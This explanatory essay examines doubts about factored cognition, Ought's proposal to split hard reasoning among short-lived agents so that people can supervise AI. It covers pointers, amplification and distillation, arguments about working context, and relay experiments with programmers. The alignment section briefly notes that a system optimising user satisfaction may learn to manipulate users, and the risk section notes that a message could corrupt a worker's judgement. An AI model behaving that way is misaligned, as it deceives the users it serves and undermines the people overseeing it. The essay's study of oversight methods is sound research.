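# Skepticism about factored cognition: working context, intuition and insight

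## What factored cognition claims and what its sceptics deny

Factored cognition is the hypothesis that people or machines can do hard thinking as many small, mostly independent tasks, each given to an agent who sees only a little of the whole problem. The name also covers research on whether this works. In 2018 this research was the main project of Ought, a non-profit that hoped to use factored cognition in training AI systems whose reasoning people could supervise. Sceptics doubt that the hypothesis covers all the thinking that matters. They think some problems need a large body of information in one mind. Experts make good judgements for reasons they cannot put into words, some concepts take years to learn, and some solutions come as a sudden insight that nobody could have assigned as a subtask.

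### The thought experiment

Ought's *Factored Cognition*, the project's introductory page, starts from the questions a person can answer in 15 minutes with a computer. There are many, since that is enough time to look up facts, calculate and weigh a few considerations, but it is too little to learn an unfamiliar field of physics and then say what a field theory looks like when supersymmetry breaks spontaneously. Suppose the person can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves. The copies are equally capable and motivated and also have 15 minutes of subjective time, but they run so fast that their answers come back immediately. Ought calls this one-step amplification. If each copy can delegate to 100 further copies, and so on, the amplification is iterated.

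Two levels of delegation produce a tree of 10,101 people, and a third level brings the count above a million. Nobody in the tree thinks for more than a quarter of an hour, but two levels already add up to about 2,500 hours of work, more than a year of full-time labour for one person.

The set-up leaves out much of what makes real organisations difficult. Ought's *Scalable mechanisms for solving cognitive tasks* assumes that the workers want to help, that each is available for about 15 minutes and never returns, and that all have the same background knowledge. An objection that workers would shirk or quarrel therefore does not address the hypothesis. The remaining problem is one of algorithm design. The worker, H, is a *bounded agent*, a person or model that gets only a short time and a small amount of information for its part of a problem. H acts as a function from one text to another, with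 no memory between calls. The task is to find a procedure f(x, n) that takes a problem x, makes at most n calls to H, and returns better solutions as n grows.

### Workspaces, budgets and pointers

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* illustrates the procedure with a multiplication, which makes a small tree:

| Place in the tree | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Root | What is 351 × 5019? | 1,761,669 |
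| Under the root | What is 300 × 5019? | 1,505,700 |
| Under the root | What is 50 × 5019? | 250,950 |
| Under the root | What is 1,505,700 + 250,950 + 5019? | 1,761,669 |

Each row is a *workspace*, the record that one bounded agent sees and writes in. It holds a question, some notes, the subquestions the agent has asked and the answers received. The agent who multiplies 50 by 5019 does not know that the number 351 occurs anywhere, and could pass part of the work to another workspace. Andreas Stuhlmüller's talk *Factored Cognition* (2018), which presented the project for Ought, explains this isolation. If a different person handles each workspace, and only briefly, nobody can build up hidden understanding, so whatever one step contributes to another has to be written down.

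A *budget* keeps the tree finite. Each workspace is allotted a number of calls, and an agent who asks a subquestion passes on some of them and gets back any that go unused. Without this limit, the tree becomes *HCH* ("Humans Consulting HCH"), an idealised tree in which a person answers a question by consulting copies of themselves, who can consult further copies in the same way.

With plain text alone, no agent can receive a million-item list as a question or return a whole book as an answer. Ought's solution is the *pointer*, a reference to a large object that agents can pass between workspaces and open piece by piece. A pointer to a novel, for instance, can open to show its first sentences and a second pointer to the rest. An agent can then ask why the protagonist of book #1 crashed the car without having read any of it. Pointers remove the limit on how much material the tree as a whole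 can handle, but they don't expand *working context*, the information an agent can take into account at one time while working on a step. Much of the scepticism concerns working context.

The hypothesis also depends on how small the workspaces are. Most examples in the talk keep questions and answers to a sentence or two, though Stuhlmüller expected the right size to be somewhat larger. Larger workspaces leave less to dispute, because if every agent had two weeks and a library, factored cognition would describe an ordinary research group. A success or failure at one workspace size may not carry over to another.

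### Why alignment researchers wanted it to work

Training a machine-learning system requires someone to supply a signal of how well it is doing. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, which no single person can perform or judge. For such tasks, developers tend to use a proxy such as reported user satisfaction, but a system that optimises this hard enough may learn to manipulate its users.

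Small steps offer a way around this, since a person who cannot judge an economic policy may still be able to judge whether two sentences imply a third. Ought's 2022 primer *Factored Cognition* distinguishes process-based systems, where people supervise the reasoning steps, from outcome-based systems, where they supervise only the final result. In the 2018 talk, Stuhlmüller argued that a process-based system could produce a bad outcome only through a sequence of steps that people endorse. He called this a better starting point but "far from a guarantee".

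The full tree grows exponentially with depth, so nobody can run a deep one. Christiano and his co-authors therefore tested a scheme that alternates two operations. In *amplification*, a person answers a question by putting subquestions to several copies of the current model and combining the replies. In *distillation*, the researchers train a faster model to give directly the answers that the person and the copies produce together. The person then works with copies of the improved model, so each round starts with better assistants while the tree stays one level deep.

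Christiano and colleagues tried this on five toy tasks, including finding the distance between two points in a directed graph of 64 vertices. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of demonstrated decompositions, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved examples. But a hand-written program decomposed the tasks in place of a person, and Christiano and colleagues state explicitly that the results provide no evidence about whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks. The experiment is evidence that distillation works when someone has already found a way to divide the task.

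Distillation also complicates the case for supervision. The distilled model reproduces the tree's answers but not its steps, as Stuhlmüller explained in a later note on the talk, so checking that the model is faithful to the tree takes further tools. One reader of the published transcript asked why researchers should decompose questions if they then discard the tree, when a few experts thinking normally could produce the same training answers with fewer resources. That is a good objection for questions that experts can answer. The same reader granted that decomposition makes sense when a task is too hard for a person. Much of the case for the tree therefore depends on whether it can do more than one person can.

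### Running any program and finding the right one

Stuhlmüller asked whether factored cognition can match the ability of a single person working over time, for essentially all important tasks. He also asked whether, if it can, large enough decomposition trees would outperform every other systematic approach to solving problems.

Ought considered it reasonable to expect that the answer to the more ambitious question was no. A yes would mean that one simple process built from 15-minute calls could match whatever institutions and tools humanity might ever develop, and that any task that now takes years of learning could be done without it. Paul Christiano, whose work the project drew on, wrote in *Capability amplification* (2019) that the problem looked less tractable than the others he had outlined.

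No one seriously disputes that a tree with subquestions and pointers is computationally universal, meaning it can run any algorithm. Ought sketches an argument for this using the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a long tape. The tape is stored behind pointers, with each cell linked to its two neighbours. Each worker reads one cell, follows one rule, and passes on a pointer to the next cell, without needing to know what the machine is computing.

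Ought's *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018) reports success with software that replayed recorded steps whenever a similar situation came up again. After two small examples in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language, the software could evaluate every further expression without human help, including expressions that loop for ever. Logicians had known this evaluation procedure since the 1930s.

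In Stuhlmüller's account, therefore, a failure of the framework would come from an inability to "come up with the program by composing short-term tasks", never from an inability to run it. This rules out the bluntest form of scepticism, that some thinking cannot be divided at all. If a computer could in principle carry out a mathematician's thinking, then some immense collection of trivial steps reproduces it.

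Computational universality gives only limited support to factored cognition, which Stuhlmüller's later note defines as a question about "relatively small, semantically meaningful pieces". A clerk who updates one cell in a simulation of a brain does a small piece of work, but it means nothing to the clerk, who cannot tell whether the reasoning is any good. Supervision needs steps that a person can understand and endorse, and universality does not guarantee them.

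### A division may exist and still be out of reach

A claim that some problem "can't be factored" may mean that no division into small meaningful steps exists. It may mean that a division exists, but bounded agents can't find it starting from the question and their shared background knowledge. Or it may mean that the agents can find a division, but it is impractical because it takes too many steps and nobody can train a model to skip them.

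Multiplication shows how these differ. Suppose workers must multiply two 100-digit numbers. They can add, and they know that multiplying means adding repeatedly, but nobody has taught them long multiplication. Within minutes they will find a correct way to divide the task, which is to add one number to itself as many times as the other requires. That takes at least 10⁹⁹ additions, far too many to carry out. Long multiplication takes 10,000 products of single digits and a comparable amount of adding, which is easily feasible. The workers can therefore find an infeasible way to divide the task even though a feasible one exists. Whether a tree of such workers would ever find the feasible one is a separate question, on which universality has no bearing.

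The gap is probably wider in less tidy subjects. Stuhlmüller considers how a tree might decide whether one sentence contradicts another without relying on the workers' understanding of the language. It could build the meaning of each sentence from the meanings of all possible pairs of sub-phrases. He concedes that this is computationally intractable, and that getting the decomposition right is substantially harder than solving the original task.

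Proponents answer the objection that the tree is too large to run with distillation, which means training a model to imitate the tree's results without running the whole tree. Partial automation would not be enough, because if a task takes 10³⁰ steps and machines handle 90 per cent of them, 10²⁹ remain. The model therefore has to replace whole branches of the tree, and it has to learn to do so from a feasible amount of training data. The talk leaves open whether it can learn from that little data. Christiano and colleagues expect the trained model to depart from the human's decomposition, perhaps by treating the problem as a whole, because solving the parts of an interesting problem independently "can be much less efficient". In the multiplication example, a model that gave the right product quickly would have found a better method than the workers used.

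Proponents answer the objection about discovery by treating the choice of method as another question to delegate. An agent can ask "What approach should we take to problem #1?", receive an approach as a pointer, and then ask for the result of applying it. A larger budget for the question about method may change the method entirely, and agents can also ask how best to look for methods. This reply depends on the premise that the search for a division can itself be divided among bounded agents. Ought's *Networks of Workspaces* describes a similar difficulty with a related proposal, in which agents inspect the tree itself for faults that no single agent can see. The Proposal fails if trees need inspection before they are large enough to carry it out.

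Work on language models has taken up the same problem. *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) has a model reason about how to split a task until it can handle each piece. That reasoning is itself demanding, so the method splits it too. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) describes current decomposition as relying on arbitrary rules of thumb in prompts and treats the best subtask size as an open question.

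### The problems Ought set itself

Ought planned to study decomposition on problems chosen because they looked hard to solve that way, and its list of them is as clear a statement of the sceptics' worries as many critics have given. Stuhlmüller's first example is a person who gives up on a tricky mathematical or programming puzzle, goes to bed, and suddenly knows the answer in the shower the next day. The question is whether a group could solve such puzzles if nobody spent more than 15 minutes on one, and Ought later ran relay experiments with programming puzzles. His second example is an exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook, which readers usually reach after building up concepts over all the earlier chapters. His third is fact-checking. People who assess a politician's claim seem to adjust internal models they cannot inspect, using heuristics they find hard to put into words,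 and a tree of subquestions would have to do as well as they do while weighing every piece of evidence explicitly.

Ought's *A set of tasks for evaluating scalable problem solving* adds questions about whole books, such as "Why didn't Harry kiss Sally?", where there is too much relevant knowledge for any one worker. Both lists also include giving personal advice, which requires a conversation with someone whose situation no worker knows in advance, and deciding what to work on next, which requires strategic reasoning.

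Success on such problems is easier to interpret than failure. If a tree solves a problem within its budget, the agents must have found a way to divide it that works within that budget. If the tree fails, the agents may have missed a good division or may have needed a much larger budget. Ought thought that a system that managed every task on the list could probably handle much more complex ones given enough calls, but it did not expect to become confident that the method worked for everything. Very large budgets might lead to failures that never appear in small trials, such as a message that corrupts the judgement of the worker who reads it.

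## The argument that some problems need one large working context

Pointers let the agents in a tree reach all of a book, a piece at a time. Some sceptics think this is not enough, because certain answers appear only to someone who has all the material in mind. Their argument has four premises:

1. The answers to some problems depend on many facts jointly.
2. The joint bearing of these facts shows only when someone holds them together.
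3. No short message can carry what one part of the facts contributes to an agent who holds the rest.
4. A bounded agent holds only a few facts and receives only short messages.

If all four are true, no bounded agent can find the answer. Since every step in a tree belongs to some bounded agent, the tree can't find it either.

Suppose a detective has three statements on file. A suspect says he stood on the platform and watched the 8:15 train leave. The railway's log shows that the 8:15 left at 8:55. A neighbour says the suspect was at her house from 8:30 until midnight. Any two of these statements could be true together, but all three cannot, so an agent who sees only two of them has no reason to suspect a lie. The *interaction order* of a problem is the number of facts that an agent must consider together to see what they jointly imply. In this example it is three, far fewer than a workspace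 can hold, so the detective's difficulty is getting the right three statements into the same workspace. A problem whose interaction order exceeded the size of every workspace would be a much stronger case for the sceptics.

### Depending on everything without needing it all at once

Imagine a lamp wired to 1,000 switches, so that flipping any one of them switches the lamp on or off. The lamp is on when an odd number of switches are up, a function computer scientists call *parity*. Whether the lamp is on depends on every switch. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, a person who has looked at 999 of them knows no more about the lamp than a person who has looked at none.

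Bounded agents can easily work out whether an odd or even number of 1,000 switches are on, even though the answer depends on every switch. Twenty agents read 50 switches each, and each passes on one bit, "odd" or "even". Another agent combines the 20 bits. The agents could even work with two bits at a time, so the interaction order is only two. An answer that depends on every fact therefore doesn't necessarily require one agent to see them all.

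The 21 agents succeed because someone has told them what to report. If nobody knows how the lamp works, the agents have to discover the rule from records of past switch positions and lamp states. An agent who studies 50 of the switches will find no pattern, because no group of 50, or even 999, is correlated with the lamp. If an agent happens to think of parity, the tree can easily check the idea against the records, but nothing in the separate pieces suggests it. The parity problem is therefore easy to divide, but agents who study it piece by piece might never find the division.

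### When no short message is enough

Parity is unusually easy to split among small agents, since one bit conveys everything that matters about 50 switches. Communication complexity, the branch of computer science that studies how much information people must exchange when each holds part of a problem, includes problems that are much harder to split. The best known is *set disjointness*, in which two people each have a list of names drawn from the same 1,000 and want to know whether any name is on both lists.

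No scheme is guaranteed to do better than sending roughly the whole list. Suppose the first person's list is S and the second person has exactly the names missing from S, so the lists do not overlap. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such cases, one for each possible S. If the cases for S and a different list T led to the same exchange of messages, that exchange would also occur if the first person held S and the second held the names missing from T, or if the first held T and the second held the names missing from S, because neither person could notice the switch. But S and T differ, so in at least one of these mixed cases some name is on both lists, and the two people would wrongly conclude that there is none. Each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ cases therefore needs a different exchange, which takes at least 1,000 bits in the worst case. Bala Kalyanasundaram and Georg Schnitger proved in 1992 that the exchange must still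 grow in proportion to the number of names even if the two people may use randomness and occasionally err.

This supports the premise about short messages, but the sceptics' conclusion does not follow. With pointers, an agent can open both lists at the same 25 names and check them for a match. Forty agents cover all 1,000 names, and another agent combines their answers. Total reading grows with the lists, but no workspace holds more than 50 entries. The result sets a minimum on the total work required, but checking a thousand names takes little work.

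The limit matters more when agents cannot go back to the material. Suppose one agent has to summarise the first list before any agent has seen the second, and the tree then discards the first list. A summary that works for every possible second list has to be about as long as the first list. A tree that reads a book once and keeps only a paragraph per chapter has the same weakness.

### The number of contexts

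Comparing two lists takes little work because the names show which entries to compare. Smith's entry on one list only needs to be checked against Smith's entry on the other. The detective may have no such guide. If any three of 1,000 statements might be the ones that conflict, a tree can be certain of finding the conflict only if every set of three appears together in at least one workspace.

A simple count gives the minimum cost. Among n facts there are C(n,r) different sets of r facts, where C(n,r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n. A context that holds k facts contains C(k,r) of these sets. Covering them all therefore takes at least C(n,r)/C(k,r) contexts. For n = 1,000 this gives:

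| Facts that must meet (r) | Contexts of 50 facts | Contexts of 100 facts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 408 | 101 |
| 3 | 8,478 | 1,028 |
| 4 | 179,840 | 10,563 |
| 5 | 3,893,925 | 109,584 |

With contexts of 50 facts, the number of contexts needed grows roughly as 20 to the power r, where r is the number of facts that must be considered together. For ten facts, it is about 26 trillion. Doubling the context size divides the number needed by about 2 to the power r, so larger contexts help most when r is large.

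A tree with two levels of delegation has 10,000 people at its base, and one with three levels has a million. By this count, the larger tree could check every set of four facts to see whether they belong together, but not every set of five. The number of workspaces actually needed is higher, because the formula assumes that almost no set of facts appears in more than one workspace. A simple scheme for pairs sorts the facts into 40 batches of 25 and gives each workspace two batches, which takes 780 workspaces. The same scheme for triples uses batches of 16, gives each workspace three, and takes 39,711 workspaces.

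A single context with all 1,000 facts would meet the requirement, but whoever holds these facts still has to notice the right three among about 166 million possible triples, and no person checks them one by one. The case for a large context therefore also has to assume that a mind with everything in view can find the important combinations with less work than checking every triple, perhaps because one fact reminds it of another, and that a tree cannot do something similar. Otherwise, the number of triples is as much of a problem for one large mind as for many small ones.

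### Summaries and concepts

Good organisation can give trees such a route too. The detective's agents could file each statement by person and time, which would put the suspect's account, the train's departure and the neighbour's evening together on one timeline. Reading 1,000 statements in batches of 50 takes 20 workspaces, and comparing the entries for one evening takes a few more. This works only if the agent who reads the railway's log writes down the delay, and telling which facts matter is a separate difficulty. Nothing in that agent's workspace marks the delay as important, and if the agent writes only that trains ran that evening, no one further up will know that anything is missing.

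The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon gave a general account of when summaries are safe in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He called a system *nearly decomposable* if the interactions within its parts are strong and those between them are weak but not negligible. One of his examples is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Heat spreads quickly between the cubicles of a room and slowly between rooms. Each room therefore behaves almost independently over a short period, and over a longer one it is affected only by something like the average temperature of the other rooms. An agent could study one room in detail and pass only its average temperature to the rest of the tree, but that wouldn't be enough to answer a question about a single cold cubicle.

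Simon thought that nearly decomposable systems were common, partly because complex things evolve more easily from stable sub-assemblies. He also warned that complex systems without this structure might largely escape human understanding. If so, the systems that people have understood in parts are a biased sample of complex systems. The warning also counts against the sceptics, because a problem too interconnected to divide into a tree of subproblems may also be too difficult for a single expert.

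People often can't tell in advance which kind of system they are dealing with. A comment in the discussion of *The Plan* (2023), a research plan for AI alignment, mentions a biology paper that called its chart of cell signals a "horror graph", in which everything affected everything else. Gas pressure is a more encouraging example, since one number summarizes the effect of an immense number of molecules. But physicists had to find the concept of pressure before anyone could pass that number on.

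Akerlof, Holden and Li (2026), in *Getting the Picture*, model this relation between concepts and working memory. A reasoner starts out knowing every entry in a table of data. At each step, the reasoner can load at most L known facts into working memory and add one conclusion that follows from them, if that conclusion belongs to a limited stock of concepts. In their example, a man chooses between two suits. The first scores 10 for quality and 3 for fit, and the second scores 2 and 8. If L is 4, he can compare the totals in one step. If L is 2, he can first work out that the first suit is ahead by 8 on quality, then that it is behind by 5 on fit, and then that it is better overall. If L is 1, he can't combine two facts, so he makes no progress.

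Akerlof and colleagues prove that a larger stock of concepts never makes a deduction take more steps and can bring new conclusions within reach. Memory and concepts are substitutes in the sense that a reasoner with every concept that applies to the data can reach any conclusion with a working memory of two, though some conclusions may take many steps.

The suits also show how a summary can lose information needed to make a choice. If one suit is better on both counts, the reasoner needs only the coarse conclusions "better quality" and "better fit". With the scores above, "better quality" and "worse fit" aren't enough to choose a suit, because they leave out the size of the differences. Akerlof and colleagues show that a man who can use only two intermediate concepts does best over the whole range of choices if he keeps the coarse ones. He can then make the easy choices but gets stuck on those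 that involve a trade-off.

This supports factored cognition only up to a point, because the model counts concepts but ignores how much each one contains. Akerlof and colleagues connect this to William Chase and Herbert Simon's 1973 chess experiment, in which players looked at a board for five seconds and then reconstructed it. When the position came from a real game, experts placed about 16 of 20 pieces correctly and novices about 4. With random positions, both groups placed about 3. On the usual interpretation, the expert remembers a familiar group of pieces as one item. But a reasoner would need 2⁵⁰⁰ concepts to treat any possible arrangement of 500 yes-or-no facts as one item. In a tree, such an arrangement also has to be passed on as text, which takes up space in the workspace that receives it. The theorem therefore supports the claim that a division exists for agents who already have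 the right concepts, but it does not show that agents without them could find it.

There is some experimental evidence that people can handle many linked constraints with little memory. *Decompose, Deduce, and Dispose* (Cheyette, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied people playing Minesweeper, a game in which numbers on a grid show how many neighbouring squares hide mines. In the first experiment, 103 people judged squares on 12 boards in an order the experimenters chose. The correct answer appeared after each judgement, and in one condition it stayed visible. People started off more accurate when the order kept memory demands low. As a board went on, accuracy held steady or improved for those who could see earlier answers and fell for those who could not. In the second experiment, 55 people chose their own order but could see the numbers only through a three-by-three window on a seven-by-seven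 board. They still averaged 92 per cent accuracy.

So a small view can be enough if a reliable record preserves earlier conclusions. Minesweeper suits this because each number concerns at most eight squares. The players also stayed with a board from beginning to end and could remember where they had been, which a bounded agent cannot do. The record in the first experiment was always correct, whereas the intermediate answers in a tree may be wrong.

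Cheyette and colleagues also built a model of the players that suggests when a partial result becomes too large to hold in memory. They measure memory load as log₂ C(2ᵛ,a) bits, where v is the number of squares under consideration and a is the number of arrangements of mines still possible. Four squares with one possible arrangement take 4 bits, and four squares with three possible arrangements take about 9. Five squares with five possible arrangements take nearly 18, more than the limit of 13.8 bits that best fitted the players' behaviour. When the load exceeds the limit, the model drops possibilities at random, which can lead to a false conclusion. Similarly, a message that reports a definite finding is short, but it can quickly become long if it has to list possibilities that depend on what others find.

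### Leaky abstractions

Engineers divide work using abstractions, simplified descriptions that let one team use a component without knowing how it works. An abstraction *leaks* when something it leaves out matters elsewhere. In the debate over John Wentworth's claim that companies show how badly people divide problems, an engineer who had served on many design teams argued that all abstractions leak. Ten people can design a better and more complex device than any of them could alone, but in the engineer's experience they have to explain things to each other constantly, and their knowledge ends up overlapping heavily. The engineer argued that the project would collapse if they were replaced with 100 people who each spent a tenth of the time on it.

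The engineer had worked on algorithms, laser specifications, programmable chips, the signal power available to the device and the needs of its users, without special talent in any of these areas. The work had to be this broad because the best solution to a laser problem was sometimes a different algorithm, and a chip problem might disappear once someone realised that the users needed something slightly different.

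Many of these cases seem to involve only two or three specialities, so the number of contexts alone does not explain why a team of 100 would fail. A few hundred meetings could bring every pair of specialities together. But a laser specialist and a programmer can help each other only if each can explain enough of their subject in the time they have. The team does not know which facts it needs to combine, and each specialist's contribution is also too long for a short message. One person's experience of ordinary teams is good evidence that splitting work into very small pieces would be inefficient, but weaker evidence that no workable division exists.

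Some very large systems work although no one understands all of them, such as the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines of code. One participant in the debate *How to partition teams to move fast?* objects that narrow interfaces between teams allow more work in parallel but make the work much less efficient. The main reply is that anyone who directs ten or more people has to split the work somehow, as SpaceX did in its early days when it divided responsibility into structures, avionics, propulsion and launch. A similar exchange in *The Plan* ends with the reply that such a split sounds great "if you already have a nice factorization of the problem". Rocket engineers could learn where to put the boundaries from decades of earlier rockets, but for a new kind of problem, finding the boundaries may be most of the work.

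Groups can also cope when a boundary fails. *Easy will always trump simple*, an essay on software engineering, describes failures caused by an interaction between components that no one person fully understands. Engineers who each understand a different part of the system meet and repair it. This is a good counterexample to the idea that one mind must hold everything. However, the engineers can question each other during the repair, and they have long experience with their own components. It is much less clear that agents with 15 minutes each and no shared memory could do the same.

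### Hessian-free optimisation

A tree might also reach the right answer without anyone in it understanding how. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, based an objection on this in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018). He imagined copies of an intelligent agent who at first knows only arithmetic. Each copy runs for at most a day, which is long enough to learn some algebra. He asked how a system of such copies could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks that uses second derivatives, which measure how quickly slopes change, without computing the full table of them. Yudkowsky chose this example because he knew of no everyday metaphor that would explain the method well enough for someone to use it in a design.

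Yudkowsky could see how the copies might do it by operating a Turing machine that runs a much more intelligent program, but then each copy would have about as much insight into the work as a dog trained to press the right levers. He compared this to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who speaks only English follows rules for manipulating Chinese symbols and the room as a whole answers questions in Chinese. Yudkowsky was willing to say that the room understands Chinese, but the person inside could not use it to order the dish they wanted. In the same way, good people who operate the parts of a system cannot ensure that it serves good ends if none of them knows what it is doing, so nobody in a tree like this could supervise the reasoning.

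The example supports the need for a large working context less than it may seem to. The main idea of Hessian-free optimisation fits on a few pages, and a person who knows calculus can hold it in mind. The copies lack the concepts, and a day is too short to acquire them. A larger workspace would not help much unless the copies also had more time. Yudkowsky himself thought a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano would ease the difficulty somewhat.

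In replies published with the objection, Christiano said that he did not rely on the claim that a system made of aligned parts is itself aligned. He thought that misalignment comes from particular optimisation pressures. He planned to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that adds capability without introducing harmful optimisation, and repeat. He agreed that aligned agents can carry out an optimisation that is not aligned, and that amplification fails if there is no other way to make the system more capable. This reasonably answers the charge that he assumed the whole would behave well, but it does not explain how agents who know only algebra would come up with a method that requires calculus.

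Christiano granted that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he expected that even people who work only for short periods would eventually converge on good enough answers. Yudkowsky compared this to a Go-playing network whose moves improve when it runs for longer, but only up to a limit. Training a second network to imitate the results of longer runs would not get past that limit, because nothing outside the system indicates which moves are better. The two disagreed about whether people working for short periods have such a limit, and neither offered evidence that would settle it.

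Christiano called this "a disagreement about the decomposability of cognitive work" and suggested that they test it by experiment. He hoped to use simple, concrete tasks on which their intuitions differed, rather than Yudkowsky's own example of inventing new algorithms, which was far beyond the machine learning of the time.

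## People solving problems when each sees only a small part

Buck Shlegeris, one of Christiano's co-authors on the amplification experiments, proposed a game that could serve as such a test. A player receives a hard programming problem by email, works on it for ten minutes, and then writes an email to the next player. New players take over until someone solves the problem. A player who sees no quick solution can list approaches for others to investigate, or shorten earlier players' notes.

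One problem Shlegeris had in mind was to find the smallest cube whose digits can form exactly five cubes. He was 75 per cent confident that he could solve it alone in five hours, but he did not know how much longer a relay would take. The game seemed impossible to him with ten seconds per player, but much easier with two weeks. He also thought that ten-minute turns would less than double the time needed to build the visible part of a web application, because that work often follows an obvious order. But he doubted that any number of copies of himself, working in ten-minute turns without translation tools, could turn a complicated English sentence into idiomatic French.

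### Forty problems in ten-minute turns

Ought ran a version of the game from September to November 2018 with 103 volunteer programmers. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually require both an idea and a program. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document for notes and a shared code editor, then handed both to someone who had seen none of the work. The relay ended when a player found the right answer, which the website checks automatically.

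The players started 40 problems and solved four. Ben Goldhaber, who led the experiment, and Owain Evans, who wrote it up with him, estimated that one of their players working alone would take 20 to 90 minutes per problem. They concluded that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than ordinary work on such problems. Their conclusion was tentative because they had not rigorously compared the relay with people working alone, and they thought players might improve with practice.

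Solving four out of 40 problems is a better result than it sounds, because most chains were short. The players worked for a total of 48 hours, or about 290 turns, an average of seven per problem. Only 25 problems had chains of more than five people. If a relay takes five times as long as one person, a problem that takes one person 45 minutes needs 23 turns, about three times the average. A method that worked at a fifth of normal speed would therefore have left many of these problems unsolved.

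Short turns are expensive because each player has to catch up before doing anything new. If a turn lasts T minutes and catching up takes r minutes, the relay needs T/(T − r) times as long as the new work alone:

| Minutes needed to catch up | 10-minute turns | 15-minute turns | 30-minute turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 times as long | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| 8 | 5 times | 2.1 times | 1.4 times |
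| 10 | no progress | 3 times | 1.5 times |
| 12 | no progress | 5 times | 1.7 times |

One player remembered ten-page documents that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. Sometimes reading the problem and the earlier attempts took a player's full ten minutes. Once a chain reaches that point, it makes no progress however many players join, although the same notes would only slow down players who had half an hour each.

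The players noticed this and began to adapt. They marked their notes with brackets and strikethroughs so others could see what to skip, and on one problem several spent their turns tidying the document and writing out next steps. The player who complained of ten-page documents made the most progress when the notes contained a job that did not require understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime.

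*Prize Strings*, one of the problems the players solved, is easy to divide into small parts. It asks how many different 30-day attendance records a pupil could have without being late more than once or absent three days in a row. There are about 206 trillion ways to fill in 30 days with "on time", "late" and "absent", but a solver needs only six running totals, one for each combination of late days so far (none or one) and current consecutive absences (none, one or two). Anyone can update these totals for the next day without seeing the records for earlier days. Players quickly built on each other's work and reached the right answer.

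The longest chain had 41 players and failed. They were counting *pandigital step numbers*, in which neighbouring digits differ by one and every digit from 0 to 9 appears. Their program tracked which digits had appeared, but one line did not mark the first digit as seen. The error was still there when the last player finished. Goldhaber and Evans thought the problem and the code were too large for anyone to find the bug in ten minutes.

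A small subtask could probably have exposed the error. The only ten-digit pandigital step number is 9876543210. A program that ignores the first digit misses the 9 and so counts none. Checking this case takes a couple of minutes and little understanding of the code, but apparently none of the 41 players thought to ask for it, or none followed it up. The players also came close on *A Scoop of Blancmange*, which requires calculating an area to eight decimal places. After 13 attempts, their answer was wrong by 0.00000001.

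These failures suggest that strangers without training often do not find a good division in ten minutes, and that the divisions they do find are inefficient. A good division may still exist, and one probably did for the step numbers. Players in the relay had little time but could see the original problem and everyone's notes, whereas an agent in a tree of workspaces sees only one self-contained question. Goldhaber and Evans said that the relay would be less relevant if such independent questions turned out to be important. Ought moved on to questions of this kind in 2019 with software called Mosaic. Goldhaber later judged that the relay had not been particularly informative about factored cognition, because nobody could tell whether the problems, the teams or the software had caused the difficulty.

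Chains of people do better when they can measure each small change. In an experiment that Maxime Derex and colleagues reported in 2019, chains of five people adjusted weights on a wheel to make it roll faster down a track. Each person had five attempts and passed on the last two settings with their speeds. The wheels became faster along the chain, but the participants' understanding of why did not improve. Letting people also pass on their theories made no noticeable difference to the speeds, and the theories narrowed what the next person tried. A Project Euler player can't measure progress this way, because the website reports only whether the final answer is right. Progress that nobody understands would also be of little use to someone who wants to supervise the reasoning.

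### The evidence from companies

In 2022, John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, drew a much harsher conclusion from the relay. A participant had told him that the notes were mostly useless, and that players spent their turns catching up or repeating earlier work until someone, usually the same person, ignored the document and solved the whole problem in a single turn. Wentworth said turns lasted about five minutes, though he was unsure; they actually lasted ten.

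He thought the story basically matched the organisers' account. It does match on the messy notes, but the players who solved *Prize Strings* did build on earlier work. The lone solver may have had a sudden insight, or may just have been better at such puzzles, having finished in ten minutes what the organisers expected to take at least 20. Either way, a relay has not divided the problem if it succeeds because one member can do everything in one turn. If some of the four solutions came about like this, then fewer than four problems were solved by dividing them.

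Wentworth argued that anyone who had worked at a company with more than a dozen people would have predicted the failure. He described the post as a deliberately one-sided statement of his intuitions, less kind than his considered view. In his examples, two people each have half the knowledge a task requires. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer knows contract law, but Wentworth expected an owner who also knew the law to write a much better contract than the two together. In his own experience, a product designer who can program does far better than a designer working with an engineer, and the same goes for borrowers who understand mortgages. There has been a financial incentive to solve this problem for centuries, and he saw no good general solution.

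Such cases show that dividing knowledge between people has drawbacks. Most people seem willing to accept them, since business owners do hire lawyers and usually get a usable contract. One reader thought the examples mostly reflect how slowly two human brains communicate, and might not carry over to AI systems.

Another reader thought the evidence from companies supported the opposite view. Among start-ups backed by the investment firm Y Combinator, he said, a company's sale price rises roughly in line with its number of employees, and almost every company sold for more than $100 million has over 100 employees. Wentworth answered that success often leads to hiring, so the employees may not have caused the success. He recalled that Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion.

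He also thought the comparison missed the point, because a group of 100 has 100 times as many working hours as one person and should get more done in a month. Factored cognition requires the group to succeed without anyone doing a large share of the thinking. Wentworth agreed that some problems divide well, and gave production lines and competitive markets as examples. But solving alignment through a tree would mean dividing every subproblem that came up, and he thought a single subproblem that people could not divide might make the whole effort fail.

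This last step does not follow if the people running the tree can recognise the difficult subproblem and give it to someone with more time. The resulting mixture of factored and ordinary work might be useful, but it would no longer support the hypothesis in its general form.

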